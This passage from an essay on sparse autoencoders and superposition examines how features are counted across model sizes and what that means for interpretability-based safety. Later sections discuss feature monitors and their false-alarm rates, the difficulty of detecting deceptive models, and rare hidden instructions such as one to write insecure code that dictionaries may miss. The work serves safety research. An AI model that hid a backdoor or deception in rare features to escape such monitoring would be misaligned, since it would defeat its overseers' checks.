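With 1,000 directions at width 1,000, the share is 1.4%. Reaching the same share at width 2,000 takes a million directions, because doubling the width squares the number required. Neither set of activations contains any features. Real activations are highly structured, so the effect should be much weaker, but some of what an autoencoder is trained to reproduce may not come from sparse features. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

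### When several latents represent one feature

Even if each latent fires on something recognisable, the number of latents can differ from the number of features, because training rewards the autoencoder for using few latents at a time, not for matching the model's own features.

A single feature can split across latents. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) found two latents for the word "United" and warned that the number of latents overstates the number of concepts. Latents that represent combinations of features can inflate the count further. A model that represents ten colours and ten shapes needs only 20 features to describe any coloured shape, such as a red circle. An autoencoder with enough latents may instead learn all 100 combinations, because it can then describe each object with one active latent instead of two.

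In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of the role of a more general one. For example, a latent for Paris might include the direction for "city", so the "city" latent would no longer have to fire on Paris. The number of latents may stay the same, but someone who tests the "city" latent on famous cities could wrongly conclude that the model has no "city" feature.

Curved features, such as the circle of days of the week described earlier, could distort the count even more. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points around a circle. Autoencoders with more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, with one latent for each. The loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents represented this one feature.

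To see what this does to a large dictionary, they treat training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. Suppose feature i occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−α), and giving it nᵢ latents leaves an error proportional to nᵢ^(−β) whenever it occurs. The total error is then

Σ i^(−α) nᵢ^(−β)

where the nᵢ must add up to N, the size of the dictionary. At the best allocation, one more latent must reduce the error equally for every feature that has latents. This makes nᵢ proportional to

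i^(−α/(1+β))

If α is above 1 + β, this falls so quickly with i that the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents, however large the dictionary becomes. The number of features found then grows only as

N^((1+β)/α)

When α is 1.5 and β is 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger yields only 5.4 times as many features. If α is below 1 + β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size.

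A single curved feature may be enough to make a dictionary find far fewer features than it has latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved and every other feature needed exactly one latent, a dictionary with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. The derivation assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that different features are perpendicular. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice.

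Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way, but much of their evidence suggests they do not. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as real features vary in strength, the autoencoders stopped benefiting after about two latents per dimension of the feature. If many latents covered one curve, each would point in nearly the same direction as its neighbours. Few latents in dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B had such close neighbours. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one the researchers examined more closely, those neighbours were dead.

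The researchers also tried to estimate α from how often latents fire. In dictionaries for Gemma models, firing frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent between 0.57 and 0.74. They effectively add 1 to these figures, which would put α at roughly 1.5 to 1.7. But by their own formula, the exponent is α itself. An α below 1 would rule out the harmful case for any positive β, although how often latents fire is an unreliable guide to how often features occur.

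### The same count from different features

Zeng and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the 1B model from three different random starting points, and the count varied by less than 1%. Tripling the training data raised it by only 5%. Neither result shows that the autoencoders found the same features, because different sets of latents can give similar counts.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and paired each latent with one in a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. Each latent has one direction for reading the activations and another for reconstructing them. They counted two latents as the same only if both directions gave the same pairing and each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its counterpart.

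For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents met this standard after training on 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For another type, the share rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstructions from autoencoders trained on 25 or 50 million tokens already preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference's did, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the latents are the right ones.

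Pairing latents whose directions are only moderately similar can be misleading. In one such pair, the first latent responded to medical topics and the second to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with very similar directions, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that the latents that change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction and lie within subspaces that recur across runs. The autoencoder may be finding the same part of the activation space each time and dividing it up differently.

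Matching features between a small model and a large one requires a baseline for how well two dictionaries for the same model agree. If 30% of the latents in an 8B model's dictionary have a counterpart in a 1B model's, the other 70% are not necessarily new features, because two dictionaries for the 8B model might agree no better. Only disagreement beyond that baseline could come from a difference between the models.

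### Do different models share features?

Ognev and colleagues trained a single dictionary on four models at once, so they didn't have to match separate dictionaries. The models come from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families and have about a billion parameters each. All four process the same text, and a procedure aligns their tokens so that each comparison covers the same passage. Each model has its own encoder, which converts its activations into values for the shared latents, and its own decoder, which converts those values back into activations. The training loss is also lower when the latent values from one model can be used to reconstruct the activations of another.

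The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. When each model activated its own 128 latents for a token, an average of 59 were active in all four models. For a typical latent, the correlation between activations in different models was 0.785, about 1.8 times the correlation when the researchers matched separate dictionaries afterwards.

Training produces some of this agreement, since the loss rewards it. A better test is to freeze the dictionary and train only a new encoder and decoder for a model that had no part in creating it. Held-out models reached 97% to 98% of the explained variance they got with their own dictionaries. A 1.8-billion-parameter model from another developer did slightly better with the frozen dictionary than with its own.

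These results make it plausible that different models share many features, but they do not show that the models use those features identically. When Ognev and colleagues scored each latent by its effect on a model's output, the scores correlated across models at only 0.48 on average. Only a minority of latents had automatic descriptions clear enough to use.

The results also don't compare sizes, because all the models have between about one and two billion parameters. An 8B model could be connected to the same dictionary, but a high score would not prove that it has no additional features, because explained variance gives little weight to rare features. Suppose that feature frequencies follow a power law in rank with an exponent of 1.35, as in the previous section's example, and that all features are equally strong when they fire. If a small model has the 100,000 most common features and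 a large one has the most common million, the extra 900,000 account for only about 0.8% of all feature activity. A shared dictionary could miss all of them and still lose less than the 3.4% that Ognev and colleagues lost with models of similar size.

Researchers could make the comparison more informative by examining rare latents directly. They could train a shared dictionary on a small and a large model, find the latents that only the large model uses, and check whether these respond to rare concepts. They would have to repeat this with two models of the same size to find out how many latents are unique to one model even without a difference in size.

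### Measures that avoid counting latents one by one

An effective count weights latents by how active they are, so that thousands of nearly silent ones do not dominate the total. *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, mentioned earlier, bases such a count on entropy. If qᵢ is latent i's share of all latent activity, the effective count is

exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

For 1,000 equally active latents, this gives exactly 1,000. Dead latents add nothing, which removes one of the faults of an ordinary count.

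Rare features also add very little to the effective count, which is a weakness. Suppose 1,000 common features share 90% of the activity equally, and 100,000 rare ones share the remaining 10% equally. The effective count is about 2,200. Increasing the number of rare features to a million gives the model nearly ten times as many features, but raises the effective count by only 26%, to about 2,800. If the autoencoder instead splits each common feature into two latents that are each active half as often, the effective count rises by 87%, even though the model hasn't changed. An entropy-based count may be useful for tracking how evenly a model spreads its activity, but it is badly suited to finding out whether larger models add rare features.

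Distillation, which trains a narrow model to imitate a wide one, could avoid the need for latents. If the narrow student lacks room for some of the features its teacher uses, part of its error should remain however long it trains. At the 27 features per dimension estimated earlier for Pythia-410M, a student of width 256 could hold about 7,000 features and one of width 512 about 14,000. If the remaining error at each width matched the importance of the features the student had to drop, that would be evidence that room for features limits small models.

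A narrow student also has fewer weights for computing features, though, so its error could level off while its layers still had room for more features. Narrowing one layer and keeping the rest of the student at full width would help separate these explanations. This would still test only what a narrow layer can hold, not whether a narrow model trained on ordinary text learns fewer features than a wide one.

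### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison should begin with models that differ only in width and were trained on the same text for the same number of tokens. Comparing the 0.5B and 8B models above mixes the effect of width with those of depth, model family and training data. Training several copies of each model from different random starting points would show how much the results vary at a fixed size.

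Each model would then need dictionaries of several sizes, up to the point where adding latents stops revealing new features. The rule for counting a latent as a feature should not become easier to satisfy in a wider layer. Researchers could test the rule on toy models with a known number of features, checking whether the count tracks that number as width changes.

Testing for a list of concepts chosen in advance would be more useful than counting all features. The list could include people, places and programming functions whose frequency in the training text is known. For each concept, researchers would look for a latent that reliably responds to it, then check whether changing the latent's activation changes the model's output as expected. This check matters because a model may not use a feature that can be read from its activations.

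The two explanations predict different results on such a list. If a larger model learns more features, it should have latents for rare concepts that the small model lacks at every dictionary size. If it represents the same features more cleanly, both models should have latents for the same concepts, but the larger model's latents should fire less often on unrelated text. Both explanations could be true, with the small model missing the rarest concepts and representing the common ones less cleanly.

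None of the studies above made this comparison. Zeng and colleagues varied model size but also changed the model family and the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues varied the dictionary on a single model, and Ognev and colleagues compared model families at roughly one size.

A small, informal experiment compared four eight-layer transformers with widths of 128, 256, 512 and 768. Each model had a dictionary of about 25,000 latents for the same layer. The wider models performed better for any fixed number of latents and appeared to contain more features. Latents that reached higher activations were more likely to have a close counterpart at other widths, which suggests that the models share their most prominent features.

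These results weakly favour a combination of both explanations. A wider model already predicts text better, so better performance with the same number of latents does not prove less interference between them. The dictionary size was also the same for every model, so the narrowest had six times as many latents per dimension as the widest. Without dictionaries of other sizes, there is no way to tell whether the narrow models had run out of features or the autoencoder had divided the same features differently.

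## What this means for interpreting large models

If larger models both separate their existing features and add new ones, the effect of scale depends on how fast the number of features grows compared with the width. For example, if a layer that represents 1 million features grows from 4,000 to 16,000 dimensions, the number of features might stay the same, grow in proportion to the width to 4 million, or grow with the square of the width to 16 million.

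In the original layer, suppose that 100 features are active at a time. This is a plausible number, since the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 latents per token on average. The last two columns apply the interference formula from Guo and colleagues, with an average active strength of 1:

| Layer | Features | Features per dimension | Smallest mean overlap | Interference with 100 active | Interference if each feature fires as often as before |
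|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 4,000 | 1 million | 250 | 0.00025 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Width 16,000, same count | 1 million | 63 | 0.00006 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Width 16,000, count grows with width | 4 million | 250 | 0.00006 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Width 16,000, count grows with width squared | 16 million | 1,000 | 0.00006 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The smallest possible mean overlap falls about fourfold in all three cases, because the Welch bound is close to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, when features greatly outnumber dimensions. With 16 million features, a typical pair is closer to perpendicular than in the original layer, even though there are four times as many features per dimension.

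Nobody knows which case is closest to real models. The number of features a network can compute grows at most roughly with the square of its width. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the nearly quadratic capacity of Adler and Shavit's networks to a threshold after each stage, which removes small errors. The approximately linear method of Hänni and colleagues reaches only about m^1.5 features, which would be 8 million here, or 500 per dimension.

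### How active features can cancel the gain

The variance of interference is proportional to the number of active features multiplied by their mean overlap. If a wider layer has a quarter of the overlap but four times as many active features, the variance doesn't change. *The Ball and the Box* describes a similar trade-off, in which the logarithm of the number of features that a layer tolerates is proportional to its width divided by the number active. That ratio is 40 in the original layer. In the wider layer, it is 160 with 100 features active and 40 with 400 active.

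The number of features active at once depends on how rare the new features are. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, going from 1 million to 16 million features raises that number by only about a fifth, and interference still falls to about 0.10. If frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of rank, the number quadruples and interference stays at 0.18.

The growth in the table's worst case could not continue for long. With 16 million features and 1,600 active, the formula from Guo and colleagues gives a critical width of about 14,700, just below the layer's 16,000. If the width quadrupled again and the number of features grew another sixteenfold, the critical width would be about 236,000 and the actual width only 64,000, so the toy model would drop many of the features. The number of features can therefore keep growing with the square of width only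 if the new features are much rarer than the old ones.

### Reading or steering one known feature

Suppose a developer knows the direction of one feature and sets an alarm to sound when the feature's reading passes 0.5. If interference follows a bell curve, the original layer gives a false alarm on about one token in 330. The wider layer gives a false alarm on fewer than one token in 50 million if 100 features are still active, but on about one in 12 if 1,600 are. For a fixed width and number of active features, the number of other features the layer represents hardly affects the false alarm rate. A monitor for one feature could therefore become more reliable even as the total number of features grows.

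These numbers describe interference from unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues warn against flagging an input just because its activations have high cosine similarity to examples of deception, since superposition gives some unrelated features positive dot products. Extra width should reduce this problem, but it may not separate features that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", because their overlap can help the model. Even a perfect reading needs careful interpretation. Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying and deception, but point out that a model can know about lies without telling them.

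A developer also has to find the right direction. Shi and colleagues describe a latent in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that appeared to detect words beginning with S. It agreed well with a classifier trained on first letters, but it did not activate on the word "short" because a separate latent for "short" had absorbed that function. Removing the "short" latent's contribution sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, while removing any other latent had little effect. A developer relying on the general latent would have missed this case, however little interference the model had.

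Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model does. This also changes the reading of every other feature by the same multiple times the cosine between the two directions. For a typical pair, the unwanted change per unit of added strength falls from about 0.016 to 0.008 when the layer widens. If the directions are spread as evenly as possible, the squares of these changes across all the other features add up to

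r/m − 1

The total side effect depends on the number of features per dimension. It is about 249 in the original layer. In the wider layer, it is about 62 with 1 million features, 249 with 4 million and 999 with 16 million. The side effect on one particular feature depends instead on overlap.

Thresholds in later layers may remove most of these small changes, so the total probably overstates the harm from gentle steering. But steering is often strong. Grindrod (2026) notes in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that a noticeable effect usually requires pushing a feature beyond its normal range, which often makes the model produce nonsense.

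### Why safety researchers want a complete list

Elhage and colleagues want to be able to show that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Checking that some features are harmless isn't enough, since a mechanism for deception or manipulation could involve a feature that nobody has found. With a complete list of features, researchers could begin to argue that certain mechanisms don't exist. They could also look for dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

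*Toy Models of Superposition* calls any method that lists all of a model's features a "solution to superposition". If a model had one feature per neuron, listing its neurons would list its features. If a model has superposition but researchers know every feature direction, they can usually use compressed sensing to convert its activations into those of an imaginary larger model without superposition. They could then trace which features the weights connect.

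A list of a model's features has to cover every kind of input. In the toy models, features that occur together often have perpendicular directions, so a researcher might find a clean description of the features for a narrow subject such as cooking. Elhage and colleagues argue that such a description isn't enough, because a safety claim has to hold for all inputs, including unusual ones.

Even with a complete list of a model's features, researchers would still need to understand how the model combines them. The features "writes code", "knows the user's password" and "is unsupervised" could each be harmless alone but dangerous in combination. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to check one by one.

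### Why the list may get longer and less complete

A dictionary with one latent per feature needs about 2rm weights, because each latent has two directions with m weights each. The original layer's dictionary would need 8 billion weights. The wider layer's dictionary would need 32 billion for the same features, 128 billion for 4 million features, and 512 billion for 16 million.

Quadrupling a model's width makes the dictionary of its features at least four times larger, even if the model learns nothing new. At constant depth, it also gives the model about sixteen times as many parameters. Relative to the model, the dictionary therefore shrinks to about a quarter of its previous size if the number of features stays fixed, stays about the same size if that number grows in proportion to width, and becomes about four times larger if it grows with width squared.

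Someone also has to work out what the latents mean. At one minute each, a million latents would take a person about eight working years, and 16 million would take more than 130. Automated labelling can reduce this work, but it cannot label a feature that has no latent.

An autoencoder is most likely to miss rare features. If it needs 1,000 examples to learn a feature that appears once in 100 million tokens, it must train on about 100 billion tokens. Missing the feature also barely affects its average error, so training does little to correct the omission.

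Rare features can be very important for safety. A hidden instruction that makes a model write insecure code might appear in almost none of the text used to train the dictionary. A dictionary that captures 99% of features still misses 10,000 out of 1 million and 160,000 out of 16 million, and the missing features tend to be the rare ones.

It is also unclear when a list of features would be complete. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents achieved a better training score than the best dictionary with two. Splitting features can therefore improve an autoencoder's training score even when the data has no finer structure.

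Leask and colleagues found signs of a related problem in GPT-2 when they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from an existing dictionary. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction, but it explained about 55% of the variation in those directions. Many latents in the larger dictionary may therefore be combinations of simpler ones, though Shi and colleagues caution that this does not establish which units the model itself uses.

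Grindrod makes a similar point from a philosophical perspective. A random sample of 25 latents from Gemma 2 2B includes one for roofing materials, one for aviation regulations and one for video compression standards. When a dictionary has more latents than the language has words, training does not favor a basic set of meanings. Larger dictionaries may produce ever more specific entries without approaching a final list.

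Finally, even a dictionary with many understandable latents may leave out activity that some of the model's behaviour depends on. Marks and colleagues explained parts of a language model with latents and kept the unexplained remainder as a separate component. According to Shi and colleagues, removing that remainder from the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted its performance.

### Whether a complete list is necessary

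Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls working out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance" and argues that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Neel Nanda used to agree, but he responds in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that, without major breakthroughs, he expects neither interpretability nor tests of a model's behaviour to provide such safeguards for systems far more capable than people. His reasons include superposition and the errors of current tools.

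Nanda still thinks interpretability is useful, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Suppose a behavioural test misses 10% of dangerous models and a monitor of internal features misses 30%. If their failures are independent, together they miss 3%. If the monitor misses every model that the behavioural test misses, it adds nothing. An incomplete set of features can therefore improve safety, but only as far as it catches problems that other tests miss.

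He is not very confident in this forecast. He says he cannot predict everything that large numbers of automated researchers might achieve, but they could, for example, inspect every latent in detail. That could spare people the work of going through a long list, but the automated researchers would still have to find the missing features.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand the mechanism completely. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them "risks widening" as models grow. Their warning is about understanding in general and doesn't rest on a measurement of entanglement, so it could prove right even if features become easier to separate.

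The pragmatic approach seems more realistic for now, since many useful claims concern only a few features. A developer can show that a known feature was active before a harmful output, or that suppressing it prevents the output, without listing millions of others. But an incomplete list of features is not enough to support a claim that the model has no mechanism for deception.

Researchers can measure how well incomplete interpretability tools work by hiding problems in a model. A 2019 post about the views of Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, describes one such test, called the "auditing game". One person alters a network, perhaps so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another person has to discover the change using only these tools. If auditors find 95 of 100 hidden changes, that is evidence that they would find similar changes in other models.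 It is weaker evidence that they would find problems nobody would think to plant.

### An early forecast about capability and interpretability

The same post, by Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, contains a forecast of how interpretability changes as models improve. Olah then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and he later co-authored the toy models paper with Elhage and colleagues. Hubinger stresses that the post is an interpretation of Olah's beliefs, not a statement by Olah. The forecast has four stages:

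- Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand.
- More complex models become harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and rely on confused ones.
- As capacity grows further, the concepts become clearer, until the model reaches roughly human-level performance.
- Beyond that point, the concepts stay clear but become alien to people.

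The toy models partly support the explanation for the second and third stages, since crowding starts to fall at the critical width. But that turning point depends on the number of active features, not on human-level performance. If the data always contain more features worth representing, a wider model might never pass the critical width.

Image models are evidence against steady improvement in the third stage. Hubinger reports Olah's observation that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate model. But InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) did at least as well as newer, more accurate models in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. Interpretability therefore does not seem to have kept improving after InceptionV1, at least for individual units.

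Language models provide some evidence that more capable models have clearer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although they trained the dictionaries only on text. In the single-layer model Grindrod examines, the word "growing" in a line from *Moby-Dick* activates one latent for forms of "grow" and another for words ending in "-ing". The larger model's concepts seem more abstract, but its dictionaries were also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

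*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to choose new vocabulary items, so that text in four languages with non-Latin scripts takes fewer tokens. The saving generally grew with model size across Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, except in the 4-billion-parameter model. One suggested reason is that languages compete for fewer parameters in small models, which fits the idea that limited capacity mixes their concepts together. But this is one narrow task, and the larger models also had more layers in which to combine word fragments.

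None of the evidence above tests whether concepts become alien beyond human-level performance. Such a test would be difficult because a latent that people can't label may represent an unfamiliar concept or mix several familiar ones. Hubinger suggests that this final decline in interpretability might disappear if AI systems helped people interpret the model.

### Waiting, building larger dictionaries or reducing sharing

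Making models larger is unlikely to remove superposition, even if the number of features stays fixed. Giving each of a million features its own dimension requires a width of one million. By the usual estimate that a layer of width m has 12m² parameters, each layer would have 12 trillion. Larger models could still make known features easier to read at much smaller widths, as the example with 16,000 dimensions shows, but developers cannot count on this if the number of active features also grows.

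Larger dictionaries can reveal rarer features in an existing model without changing it. Shi and colleagues report that larger dictionaries better recovered the state of the board in models trained on board games, where researchers know the true state. But in the tests of first-letter spelling, absorption became more common as dictionaries grew, reaching about 35%. A larger dictionary may therefore be better for finding rare features but worse for monitoring a general one. Developers could use several dictionary sizes and check each on concepts they already know.

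Training models to have less overlap between features would address the cause of entanglement. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a penalty on the size of activations removes superposition but increases the loss. They point out that intervening during training has an advantage over analysing the model afterwards, because interference already pushes the network to separate its features. An autoencoder trained later has to work with whatever superposition remains.

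*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) concludes that it is unsettled whether making neurons more specialised reduces performance. It cites one study in which making neurons less specialised improved performance and another that found a positive correlation between specialisation and a model's capacity. Elhage and colleagues argue that sharing neurons between features helps when the number of neurons is fixed, but that if inactive neurons required no computation, a model could have a separate neuron for each feature and would gain much less from sharing. Mixture-of-experts models move in this direction. Barez and colleagues also list methods that make features, weights or attention sparse during training.

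The most encouraging evidence at scale comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), in which researchers added a module for human-understandable concepts to two kinds of language model and trained them across a thousandfold range of compute. All four of their interpretability measures improved with compute, and the module caused only a small, fixed change in the exponents that describe how performance scales. The researchers used the smaller models to predict the results for Steerling, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and their prediction of its loss was within 0.11 nats (the unit of cross-entropy loss) of the actual value.

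If the module makes the exponent worse by even 0.01, the reducible part of the loss is about 7% higher after a thousandfold increase in compute and about 15% higher after a millionfold increase. Improvement on four chosen measures doesn't prove that features share fewer dimensions, or that the model has no important concepts outside the module.

A model without superposition would be useful for research even if it performed too poorly to deploy. Elhage and colleagues suggest using one to obtain a list of true features. Researchers could then check whether a dictionary trained on an ordinary model finds the same features and identify any it misses.
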